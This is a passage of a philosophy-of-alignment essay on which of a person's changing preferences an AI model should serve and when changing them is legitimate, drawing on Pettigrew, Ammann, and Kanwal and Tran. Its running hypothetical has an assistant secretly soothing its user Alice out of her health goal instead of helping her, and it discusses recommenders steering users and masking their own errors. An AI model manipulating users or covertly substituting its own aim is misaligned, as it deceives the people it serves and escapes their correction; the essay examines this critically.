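Harsanyi gave authority to informed preferences. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. To apply this test, the assistant would have to estimate whether Alice would still want a burger after repeatedly picturing its effects on her health at moments when doing so could influence her.

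Brandt's test relies only on facts and logic, so nobody else's values decide the result. But thinking vividly about facts can also destroy desires that aren't based on a mistake. Someone who pictured the digestive system in enough detail might stop enjoying dinner parties, but it would be odd to conclude that she had been wrong to enjoy them.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear liquids instead. Asking what the informed version would want for the actual person, rather than for itself, matters because a fully informed person's own wants may suit only someone fully informed. An Alice who always kept the facts in mind would need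 no reminders about her diet, but she might want the real Alice to get them, and might even want the assistant to keep refusing the real Alice's late-night orders.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that full information includes knowing what it is like to live in a certain way, and no single mind could know this for every life open to a person. Someone who knew what both strict dieting and carefree eating were like might also be too different from Alice to speak for her. A defender of the full-information view can answer that full information is only an ideal, and that a little information often exposes an error, as one medical fact does for Lonnie. That answer is probably good enough for mistakes like his, but not for Alice if she knows the facts and has come to care about them less.

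### What the person endorses on reflection

In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt compared addicts who have the same craving. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to act on a different desire, while a willing addict is content to act on his craving. This distinction suggests that the preference with authority is the one a person wants to act on, though Frankfurt was not writing about which preferences others should serve. When Alice asked for help resisting fast food, she resembled the unwilling addict. On this view, the assistant should keep refusing for as long as she does not want to act on her craving.

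Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a wish about a desire should have more authority than the desire itself. If the wish needs the backing of a further wish, then so does that one, and the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises.

Pettigrew thinks that a person's wish to have different preferences settles some cases. Giang values seriousness and has no patience for jokes, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending more time with his friend Gail would bring this about, so he has good reason to do it. In other cases, the person could just as well give up the wish as change the preference. Someone who enjoys reality television but would prefer to enjoy Handel might learn to like Handel, or might decide that his ambition was only snobbery.

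People's wishes about their desires also tend to change along with the desires. Someone who prefers to remain childless, and is glad to have that preference, may have a child and then prefer parenthood and be glad of that instead. If Alice has stopped minding her craving, her earlier and present selves each endorse their own preference, so asking what she endorses doesn't settle which preference to follow.

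### What the person will approve of afterwards

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend steering people while leaving them free to choose, for example by placing fruit before cake in a cafeteria. Their test is whether this makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three situations in which someone might apply it:

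- People have a clear preference already, and the nudge helps them satisfy it.
- People have a problem of self-control, and the nudge helps them overcome it.
- People would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it.

Alice's original instruction describes a problem of self-control, so a refusal passes the test if she still sees it that way. Robert Sugden, an economist and critic of nudging, has questioned how many people see their own behavior as a self-control problem. Someone who eats badly and sometimes regrets it may not think she has a problem that others should solve.

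The test is least useful when the nudge produces the preference. According to a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, people in this situation will be happy with the result and may be grateful, but whoever steered them cannot claim to have served a preference they already had. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test has no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that facts about people's welfare may decide such cases, although it is doubtful whether very different lives can be compared that way. Alice's assistant passes the test by soothing her, since she ends up endorsing what it did, but it might also have passed by getting her to love vegetables.

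Pettigrew gives an example in which later approval is plainly a bad guide. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad that she had that child and not another. But she would be just as glad of the child she had after waiting, so her future approval favors neither choice, and her present preference for waiting should decide.

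Approval also doesn't show how good the outcome is. Suppose someone is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, has no preference beforehand, and will be glad afterwards of whichever she reads. The bleak novel would lower her spirits so much that she would rate having read it low and having read the cheerful one even lower. After the cheerful novel, she would rate both higher than she would after the bleak one. She should therefore read the cheerful one, even though she would approve of either choice. A company that asks its users only whether they are glad they followed its recommendations could miss this difference.

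Pettigrew has since applied the same point to nudges. People may call a nudge legitimate only because it changed their values, so he looks for a replacement test that also counts the values they held at other times.

### What the person used to want

When Derek Parfit was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, he asks whether that desire gives him a reason to write poems now that he has lost it. Going without something we no longer want is often no loss, as when someone wanted an ice cream an hour ago but doesn't now. But the young Parfit's desire was not "conditional on its own persistence", because he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. Alice's instruction was also unconditional in this way, since she told the assistant to refuse no matter what she said later.

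Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years earlier. He credits Parfit and James Griffin with a possible counterexample, in which an atheist who has always valued facing death without religion is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not call one, which suggests that his past values still count. Pettigrew thinks that the man's values haven't changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts the man with an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on her way home and asks for a priest. Her values have changed, and it seems permissible for her to act on the new ones.

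The same distinction applies to Alice. If she is only tempted, an assistant that refuses her order is acting on a preference she still holds. If she has really changed her mind, her old instruction matters only if preferences she no longer holds still count.

Pettigrew argues that a person's past preferences sometimes have authority. He describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Similarly, Blandine spent years practising and studying for a life in music when she would have liked to see her friends. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her sacrifices helped her win a university place, so when friends invite her to join a band, she may reasonably give some weight to her old ambition. Pettigrew goes further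 and argues that benefiting from a past self's sacrifices can create an obligation to that self. If Alice is healthier today because she spent a year refusing food she wanted, she may owe something to her past self.

An important difference between the two cases is that Roshni's grandmother never abandoned her hope, while Blandine abandoned her ambition. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves didn't abandon it either, because they ceased to exist with their values intact and a later self held different ones. This will convince only those who already think of a person as a series of selves. On the more familiar view that Blandine is one woman who changed her mind, her old ambition looks like a request she has withdrawn. Oxford Podcasts' *Past Desires and Well-being* (2013) summarises a talk which held that fulfilling past desires does not make people better off now, even if well-being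 consists of fulfilled desires.

In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that most good reasons for acting come from our reasons for having a desire, not from the desire itself. On this view, Alice should ask whether good health or untroubled meals are more worth wanting, regardless of which she wants more. But an assistant that answered this question for her would need its own view of what is worth wanting, and she might not share it.

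### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses someone who will regret either choice. If you marry, you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay unmarried, you will prefer being married. Suppose you would value the two lives as follows:

| | Value you would give to being married | Value you would give to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
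| If you marry | 6 | 8 |
| If you stay unmarried | 5 | −3 |

Bykvist argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. The figures to compare are therefore 6 and −3, so you should marry, even though you will then wish you hadn't. Pettigrew gives an example with the same structure. One menu gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you sorbet. The other gives you a pill that makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then serves you chocolate. The first menu is clearly better, even though you would prefer chocolate after either pill.

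The marriage example also shows why it is hard to define well-being by preferences that change. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that an account of well-being risks incoherence if desires determine what is good for a person and preferences determine what is better. In the table, the person's life is good by her own standards if she is married and bad by her own standards if she is unmarried. Yet if she is married, she prefers the unmarried life, so a bad life would be better for her than a good one.

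If we judge each life Alice could lead only by the values she would hold while leading it, her assistant may do well to soothe her. A soothed Alice might rate her life at 7, whereas if the assistant kept encouraging her, she would be healthier but find the effort wearing, and might rate her life at 5. The soothed Alice's rating may fall later if her health fails, and that would count too. But the values she had before the assistant began to soothe her would no longer count once she lost them.

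Pettigrew has a further objection to a version of this view that judges each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. He imagines a writer who badly wants to have finished a novel. During the years she spends writing it, she has only a half-written book, which she cares little about. Once she finishes it, she no longer cares much about having written it. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, but it still seems rational for her to write the book.

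### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group by averaging how the selves value each possible life:

value of a life = w_past × u_past + w_present × u_present + w_future × u_future

The weights, w, add up to 1. Each future self judges only the life it would be leading. If the outcome is uncertain, the present self also averages over the possibilities, using its current beliefs about how likely each one is.

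Suppose that Alice could change permanently to a healthy diet. The Alice who gave the instruction values that life at 8, the present Alice values it at −2, and the Alice who had lived it for some years would value it at 5. All of them value her old life, with fast food, at 0. The result depends on the weights of the past, present and future selves:

weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1: 0.8 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.3

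weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3: 2.4 − 0.8 + 1.5 = 3.1

With the first set of weights, Alice should keep her old life and the assistant should order the burger, but with the second, she should change. If her past and future selves have equal weights, her present self's preference prevails only if that self's weight is more than about 76%.

Pettigrew finds few rules that every rational person must follow in weighting their past, present and future selves. He does not require equal weights, because the present self could then feel alienated from its own decisions. But he thinks people have reason to give more weight to selves with whom they are closely connected through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. In one version of Aneri's case, past selves have no weight, police work is worth 3 to her now and 10 to her future self as an officer, and conservation is worth 5 to both.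 She should join the police if her future self has a weight of more than 2/7.

Giving less weight to selves with distant values prevents a future self from winning just by wanting something very strongly. Pettigrew's example is Fernando, who wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity but expects that by retirement he will want the money to go to his children. The more strongly the retired Fernando opposes the donation, the further his values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight he gets. The same rule would give less weight to the influenced Bob, who has come to love conspiracy content, a change that natural Bob dreads. If people reset the weights after each small step, the rule would protect them less well from a system that changed them gradually, because each new self would closely resemble the one before.

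The selves must also measure value on the same scale. If the present Alice's −2 stood for a dislike five times as strong, the second total above would fall from 3.1 to −0.1 and reverse the decision. One proposal is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a person could then raise the value of everything else in their life by imagining a worse catastrophe. Another proposal is for people to imagine being each of their selves and compare, but this is hardest when the change is large, which is also when the comparison matters most.

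Pettigrew wrote for people making their own decisions, and he leaves the weights largely to the present self. An assistant that used his method would have to ask Alice for her weights, and she would choose them while wanting a burger. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that averaging a person's selves ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Alice has one body and one life to plan, and a friend would not usually treat her as several people.

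### Choices whose value cannot be known beforehand

These calculations require people to estimate how much a future self would value its life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that sometimes they can't. People can learn what parenthood is like only by having a child, and doing so may also change what they care about. Someone who has never been a parent therefore can't estimate one of the values needed for the average.

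Pettigrew answers that a prospective parent who doesn't know how much she will value parenthood faces ordinary uncertainty. She can list the values it might have for her and use other people's experience to estimate how likely each one is. If 70% of people like her value it at 10 and 30% at −5, its expected value is 5.5.

Paul objects that someone who reasons like this is deferring to other people's values and so isn't making the decision authentically. She suggests that people can instead choose a new life to discover what it is like and who they will become. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that sparse statistics about other people don't give a person knowledge of how likely the outcomes are for them. Pettigrew agrees but thinks a person can have justified estimates without knowledge. Where the evidence supports a range of estimates, the person may reasonably act on any of them.

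Alice knows what a burger tastes like, but she may not know what it is like to have eaten well for years, or to have stopped worrying about her health. A company with records of many similar users might forecast her satisfaction better than she could. If Alice uses the forecast as evidence, Pettigrew's answer seems good enough. Paul's worry is more serious if the assistant uses the forecast to choose for her, because then neither the values nor the decision would be Alice's.

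### Wanting what one can get

A person's circumstances can also shape what they want. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what a person can have. Elster distrusted preferences that adjust without the person's awareness, and contrasted them with desires the person deliberately shapes. The concern is greatest for people in oppressive conditions. A woman who has never been allowed to study may say she doesn't want to, but that is a poor reason to deny her a school place.

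People often give up aims they cannot achieve and come to care about other aims, and this is usually sensible. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that these adaptive preferences can deserve as much respect as any others if the person endorses them on reflection. For example, a reader whose new job leaves him ten free minutes a day might come to prefer short clips and, after thinking about it, be content with the change. This defence is less convincing if the same circumstances have also shaped the standards people use when they reflect.

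In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke asks when it is right to satisfy people by changing what they want. Preference utilitarians judge actions by how far they satisfy people's preferences, which can be done by changing either what people have or what they want. If Ann has a banana but wants an apple, you can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Zinke thinks changing preferences is sometimes right. For example, if a teenager with a terrible voice dreams of becoming a pop star, her parents might interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, a friend might try to change one partner's mind.

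But Zinke also imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. Everyone connected to it would have perfectly satisfied preferences. We couldn't object that people prefer not to have their preferences altered, since the machine could change that preference first. Parfit had a milder example, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and then gives you an ample supply. You wake each day with an intense desire that you can satisfy at once, but this hardly seems to benefit you.

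Zinke considers a rule that people's preferences may be changed only if their existing ones cannot be satisfied. This rule would permit the parents' efforts but forbid the machine. Alice's assistant broke it, because it could have helped her eat well. But preference utilitarians cannot justify the rule on their own terms, because they count every satisfied preference as good, however it arose. Zinke thinks the justification must come from something else, such as autonomy or the importance of being the author of one's own preferences. If so, developers could not tell from even a perfect measure of preference satisfaction whether their system had benefited its users.

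### Whether there is a true preference to find

The search for a person's true preference assumes that they have one before anyone asks, but experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971 cast doubt on this. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price for giving up the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that how they are asked influences the result. In this case neither answer is clearly a mistake, so there is no better reason to treat one as the true preference than the other.

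Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that many behavioural economists nevertheless assume an "inner rational agent". These economists picture each person as having consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and try to recover those preferences by removing the errors. Infante and colleagues objected that psychology offers no account of such an agent. A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He hasn't reasoned badly, but has a stronger desire for whichever he sees first, so better reasoning would not reveal which one he truly prefers. The objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which treats the preferences of a reflective "system 2" as the user's own.

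Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that such "purified" preferences cannot be the standard, because behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options. But Hausman tries to justify some paternalistic nudges anyway.

The evidence doesn't show that all preferences are unstable. The two bets were unfamiliar and fairly close in value, whereas hardly anyone's preference for good health over constant pain depends on how the question is put. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that uses only stable preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another if the person would never choose the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. By this standard, the diner has no preference between cake and fruit but may firmly prefer either to going hungry.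 The method often gives no answer in disputed cases like Alice's, but using it would prevent many kinds of harm.

People's values may also be more stable than their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences out of values and reasons, so an assistant should try to learn those too. A shopper choosing eggs may weigh price against animal welfare differently from one week to the next but care about both throughout. An assistant could learn that she cares about both, even if she has no fixed ranking of eggs.

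Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish becoming better informed from genuine value change. People become better informed by learning facts, discovering what they enjoy or thinking harder about what they want. An assistant can then reasonably aim for the preferences they would have with more information and thought. Values may change through gradual drift, a deliberate effort to care about something new, or a transformative experience. In these cases, neither the old preference nor the new one is more informed or more rational. For example, Alice might want fast food because good news from her doctor has left her better informed, or because her values have changed and she cares less about a long life than she did.

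It can be hard to tell whether a person has discovered a preference she already had or acquired a new one. Someone who starts to enjoy opera after a year of lessons may have done either, and she might describe the change the same way in both cases.

Because values can change in this way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, not to satisfy preferences. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and wouldn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard. It would respect the values behind a request, sometimes over the request itself, and would leave the person free to change without manipulating them. With Alice, it might mention her earlier instruction, ask what had changed, and help her make an informed choice.

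Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this kind of approach, since people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve. But an assistant can follow these standards only if they specify which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society.

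## When helping a person change is legitimate

Nearly everyone accepts some ways of changing what another person wants. A smoker who sees a therapist to stop craving cigarettes is asking for her preferences to change, and the therapist does not wrong her by succeeding. It is harder to say which other changes a system may bring about, especially if nobody asked for them.

### The case for helping

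Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the main reason for building a system, as with teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. A tutor, for example, should interest a pupil in the subject as well as get her through the exam. Refusing to influence people can also harm them. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could trap users in preferences they would rather lose. If a reader wants to get back into long articles, an app that keeps playing him clips because he clicks on them makes that harder.

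It may also be impossible to leave preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that no interactive system is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder, which affects what people learn to do and eventually what they want. According to Franklin and colleagues, people on average prefer activities they find easy, so even the position of a button could affect what they want. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring this influence to trying to make an algorithm fair by withholding people's race or sex from it, which leaves the effect in place but unexamined.

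Even if some influence is unavoidable, a company can still choose how much to exert and in which direction, and has to justify both. For example, a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, but that doesn't entitle its owner to put cake there because cake earns the most.

Kanwal and Tran also observe that schools and public health programmes shape preferences on purpose. Doctors see a liking for cigarettes as partly the product of addiction and misinformation, so they consider it legitimate to try to change it. But teachers and doctors usually answer to professional bodies and courts for their methods, while the company behind a recommender may have no comparable oversight of its ranking formula.

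### Reaching for a value one does not yet hold

People also want help with changes whose value they can't yet fully see. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that pursuing such a change can be a rational way to acquire new values. Nora Ammann, a researcher who has applied Callard's work to AI, gives the example of Daniel, who dozes off at a jazz concert but suspects that his jazz-loving friend hears something he is missing. He listens attentively for several weeks, struggling to concentrate at first, and comes to love the music as his friend does.

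When Daniel starts, he doesn't yet love jazz, so he can't give that as his reason. Callard calls his reason "proleptic", meaning it rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". His case differs from Harsanyi's Ron, who would want the right medicine as soon as someone told him the facts. Daniel has to listen to jazz to come to enjoy it, because no fact he could be told would make him enjoy the next concert.

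A sceptic might reply that Daniel always wanted pleasure and has merely found a new source of it. Ammann answers that anyone can explain any change this way by supposing a deeper value that stayed the same, and that we learn nothing about a particular change from an explanation that fits every possible one. This seems right as a reply to the claim that values never really change, but it doesn't rule out that the sceptic is right about Daniel.

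When someone is trying to change their preferences, their behaviour can mislead a system that learns from it. Suppose Daniel wants to learn to like jazz. In his first weeks he would probably skip a lot of it, and an app that learned from skips would stop playing it. To help him, the app would have to count his repeated attempts to listen as evidence too, or let him say what he was trying to do.

But aspiration is a poor justification for change that nobody asked for. Daniel had his suspicion about jazz before any system acted on it, but advertisers are good at creating such suspicions, and a company could claim that almost any product serves a wish its customers have only begun to feel. That claim is more believable if the person showed some sign of the wish before the company suggested the product.

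### The case against steering

Critics object to a system steering people, by which they mean moving them, unasked, towards the preference it judges to be true or better. One objection is that the system may be wrong. Suppose it correctly identifies the true preference of 70% of its users, and that steering someone wrongly does twice as much harm as steering them correctly does good. For every 100 users it steers, it would do 70 units of good and 60 of harm. If its accuracy were below two thirds, it would do more harm than good.

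Steering may also hide the system's mistakes. If the system moved all 100 users to the preferences it had predicted, their later choices would all match its predictions. Its measured accuracy would rise from 70% to 100%, even though it had moved 30 people away from what they truly preferred. A satisfaction survey might not reveal the problem, since steering can change how people judge the result.

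Carroll and colleagues argue that even developers who cared only about users' welfare would find it hard to avoid undesirable influence, and that real developers face strong economic pressure that often conflicts with that welfare. Producing a chosen change is easier than avoiding unwanted ones, because a company can reward its system for the chosen change but has to know what the side effects are to avoid them. A company's interests might also bias its view of what users truly prefer. For example, a music company might sincerely believe that its listeners' true preferences include whichever genre is cheapest to license.

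Finally, one system can act on millions of people at once. A therapist who misjudges what her clients really want harms those clients, and other therapists make different mistakes. The same misjudgement in a popular assistant would push everyone it affected in the same direction. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have so often been wrong about what is valuable, they should protect their freedom to change their minds. If one system moved everyone towards the same supposedly better preferences, fewer people would be living in ways that might reveal a mistake.

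In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents also opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions and others wanted the system to be impartial, but they disagreed about which biases it had. Some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one, so there may be no direction of influence that everyone would accept as neutral.

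These objections are much weaker against the smoker's therapist. The smoker chose the goal herself, so nobody had to guess her true preference, and she approved of the change before it could affect her judgement. But an assistant that helped her quit would have an owner with its own interests, which might include keeping her subscribed after she stopped smoking.

### Ammann's account of legitimate change

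In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann borrows the word from political philosophy, where people can call a government legitimate because of how it came to power and still think its policies are bad.

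Ammann compares Daniel with two others who come to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender starts showing Finley videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. All three end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to direct or stop hers. Finley's case is mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but the recommender started the process, served its owner's commercial interests, and may have exploited compulsive habits that made it harder to stop.

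The account therefore uses two tests. How far did the person determine the process, and could they have slowed, stopped or redirected it?

A system can fail Ammann's standard even if it changes nobody. Ammann describes "value collapse", an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which a simple measure of a value crowds out the value itself. Someone who cares about health starts counting steps, focuses on whatever raises the count, and gradually stops noticing other aspects of health. They then miss the experiences that would have shown them what the measure leaves out. An assistant that suggested hobbies from a fixed list of its user's values might cause the same collapse more efficiently, because it would never suggest anything that could lead the user to value something new.

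Ammann accepts that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case, and several examples support this:

- A depressed patient chooses to take an antidepressant and begins to enjoy life again, which seems legitimate. If the drug instead has a rare effect that nobody mentioned and leaves her with alarming new desires, her choice to take it doesn't make that change legitimate.
- A pacifist accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. This makes him slightly readier to take the next pill, and so on. He chooses each pill freely but ends up as someone he would have refused to become.
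- A child doesn't choose to go to school, and can't leave when she likes, but few people think that all the values she acquires there are illegitimate.
- An addict enters a clinic that won't let him leave for a week. He can't stop the process halfway, and that is why he chose it.

The patient's case suggests that people must know roughly what a change will involve. Daniel didn't know what loving jazz would be like, but he could try a little and stop. It seems reasonable to let foresight and the ability to stop partly make up for each other, so someone entering the locked clinic needs to know more in advance than someone who can back out at any time.

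But the ability to stop is only useful to someone who might still want to. Once Elsa loves jazz and the cult, she would stay even if its leaders let her leave. A stop button in an app has the same weakness if the app has changed how its user decides whether to press it. It would help to ask the user at the start what result would make her want to stop, and to show her that answer later.

### Preferences about how preferences change

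Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that the difference depends partly on "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how a preference forms.

Several writers have proposed tests for whether an influence is legitimate. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to hidden influence because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Thaler condemns "sludge", which makes it harder for people to do what is good for them or encourages them to act against their own aims, often by adding friction such as a long cancellation form. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that steering people is ethical if it helps them reach their own goals without coercion, but not if it changes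 those goals.

The tests can give different results. A recommender that announced it was making users fonder of gambling would pass Colburn's test but fail Thaler's. A hidden nudge towards a pension that the employee wants anyway would pass Thaler's but fail Colburn's. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. In their view, manipulation differs from self-development because it happens without the person's permission and reduces their autonomy.

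Ashton and Franklin's own test is whether the person's meta-preferences favour the change. A recommender that had data only on people's likes and dislikes couldn't identify which ones they would welcome help changing, such as a guilty pleasure in bad films or a dislike of exercise. They add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change even that.

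This test would also supply information missing from the model in which Bob and Diana have identical rewards. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a person score the move from one cognitive state to another, as well as the actions taken in each. Suppose that tired Diana, who scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, scores becoming energetic at +150. A single nudge is then worth 50 to her, which is more than the 10 for being left alone. If natural Bob scores becoming a conspiracy theorist at −150, his first piece of conspiracy content is worth −250 to him. The trainer may therefore nudge Diana, but the recommender must leave Bob alone, even though their other scores are the same.

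Meta-preferences can't decide everything, though. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who adores trashy novels and vaguely feels that he ought to read better ones may be best left alone. People may also have no view about a method they have never heard of. And if a system has changed someone's meta-preferences as well, asking about them only shows whether the system succeeded in changing them.

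### The five conditions of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn similar concerns into conditions that engineers could in principle check. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over time, but may use only policies that meet five conditions. They call these conditions meta-preferences, although designers set them and the person may never have considered them.

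**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers. If D(t) measures how much the layers disagree at time t, and γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later conflict, then

Σ γ^t × D(t) ≤ a chosen tolerance

Suppose a smoker wants to quit, and her conflict is measured every week for a year on a scale from 0 to 1, with γ equal to 1. If quitting means eight weeks at 0.8 and 44 weeks at 0.1, the total is 10.8. If the assistant instead persuades her to stop worrying about smoking, and her conflict falls to 0.1 at once, the total is 5.2. Any tolerance high enough to let her quit would therefore also let the assistant talk her out of quitting.

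**Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This has the same weakness as scoring a system by final approval. Kanwal and Tran use a single final date for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period.

**Bounded influence** limits how far the system moves someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. The gap at time t is

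Δ(t) = distance between the expected preferences under the system and under the baseline

and the policy must satisfy both

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max, for every t

B is a total budget. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but the formula doesn't do this, because Δ(t) measures the whole gap at that moment and not how much the gap has just grown. Suppose preference means the probability of choosing some option, measured weekly for a year, with δ_max set to 0.15 and B to 6:

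| Change caused by the system | Largest gap | Total for the year | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.02 a week for ten weeks, then stays | 0.20 | 9.50 | No |
| Jumps by 0.10 in the first week, then stays | 0.10 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Jumps by 0.15 for one week, then disappears | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

The formula forbids the slowest change and allows both sudden ones. It also counts a lasting change again every week, so a brief change uses almost none of the budget, even if it happens in the week of an election. Limiting the gap's growth to 0.05 a week would come closer to what Kanwal and Tran describe, because it would allow the gradual change and forbid the two jumps. They would still need to limit the total gap, since growth of 0.02 a week adds up to 1 in 50 weeks, enough to turn someone who never chose an option into someone who always does.

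Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence. If a feed were equally likely to move a person 0.4 to the left or 0.4 to the right, the expected preference would not change, so the formula would give an influence of zero.

**Epistemic integrity** requires that no factual belief affecting the person's preferences be expected to become less accurate. It doesn't cover moral disagreement. If Alice correctly believes she has a 20% chance of heart disease, an assistant may not soothe her by convincing her it is 10%. But it may distract her from the risk, because rarely thinking about a fact isn't a factual error.

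**Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to protect the person's future options when it is unsure what they want. The less confident it is, the more it should favour actions that let them change course later. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this condition. They present the whole framework as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

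### Four cases

We can compare the proposals on four cases. The smoker has asked an assistant to help her quit. A music app plays a rock fan jazz he didn't ask for, which widens his taste. Alice's assistant uses only true statements to soothe her until she no longer minds eating badly. A news feed moves a voter towards one party by choosing which true stories he sees.

| Case | Ammann's account | Preferences about change | Kanwal and Tran's conditions |
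|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Legitimate | Legitimate | Depends on the baseline |
| Rock fan | Mixed | Unknown until someone asks him | Met if the change is small |
| Soothed Alice | Illegitimate | Illegitimate by her earlier wishes, acceptable by her present ones | May be met, depending on the influence limit |
| Voter | Mostly illegitimate | Illegitimate if he objects to the method | May be met if the change is small or brief |

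The proposals based on self-determination and on people's own wishes agree about the smoker. Bounded influence fits her case poorly because a successful programme takes her far from where she would have been without help. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction, and they suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. Comparing the assistant with a good human counsellor would solve the problem, but only because someone has already judged that what counsellors do is acceptable.

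Whether the app may introduce the rock fan to jazz depends largely on details that measuring his taste wouldn't reveal. If the app labels the jazz as something new, lets him skip it and adjusts to his skips, he keeps most of the control that Ammann cares about. The empowerment condition even gives the app some reason to try, since he ends up with more music he can enjoy. If the company chose jazz because its royalties are lower, Thaler's test would raise a concern, but Kanwal and Tran have no condition about motive. The low stakes probably justify trying a few songs without permission, but they wouldn't justify continuing after he has said that he likes his music as it is.

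These criteria differ most on Alice's case. Soothing her reduces the conflict between her wants and her goals, she endorses the result, and no false belief has grown, so the change meets those three conditions. Whether it exceeds the influence limit depends on numbers someone has to choose, and it might fail the empowerment condition if her declining health counts as a loss of options. Ammann's account rules out the change more directly, because Alice asked for help with eating well and the assistant replaced that project with another without telling her, so she had no chance to redirect it.

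*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that systems with more power over how preferences form should meet stronger requirements for disclosure, reflective endorsement, reversibility, ways for users to contest what the system does, and independent measures of well-being. Kanwal and Tran also want stricter requirements for more influential systems. In Alice's case, disclosure and independent measurement would help the most. She might have objected if the assistant had told her in the first week that it planned to make her worry less instead of eat better, and her blood test results would not improve just because she felt calmer.

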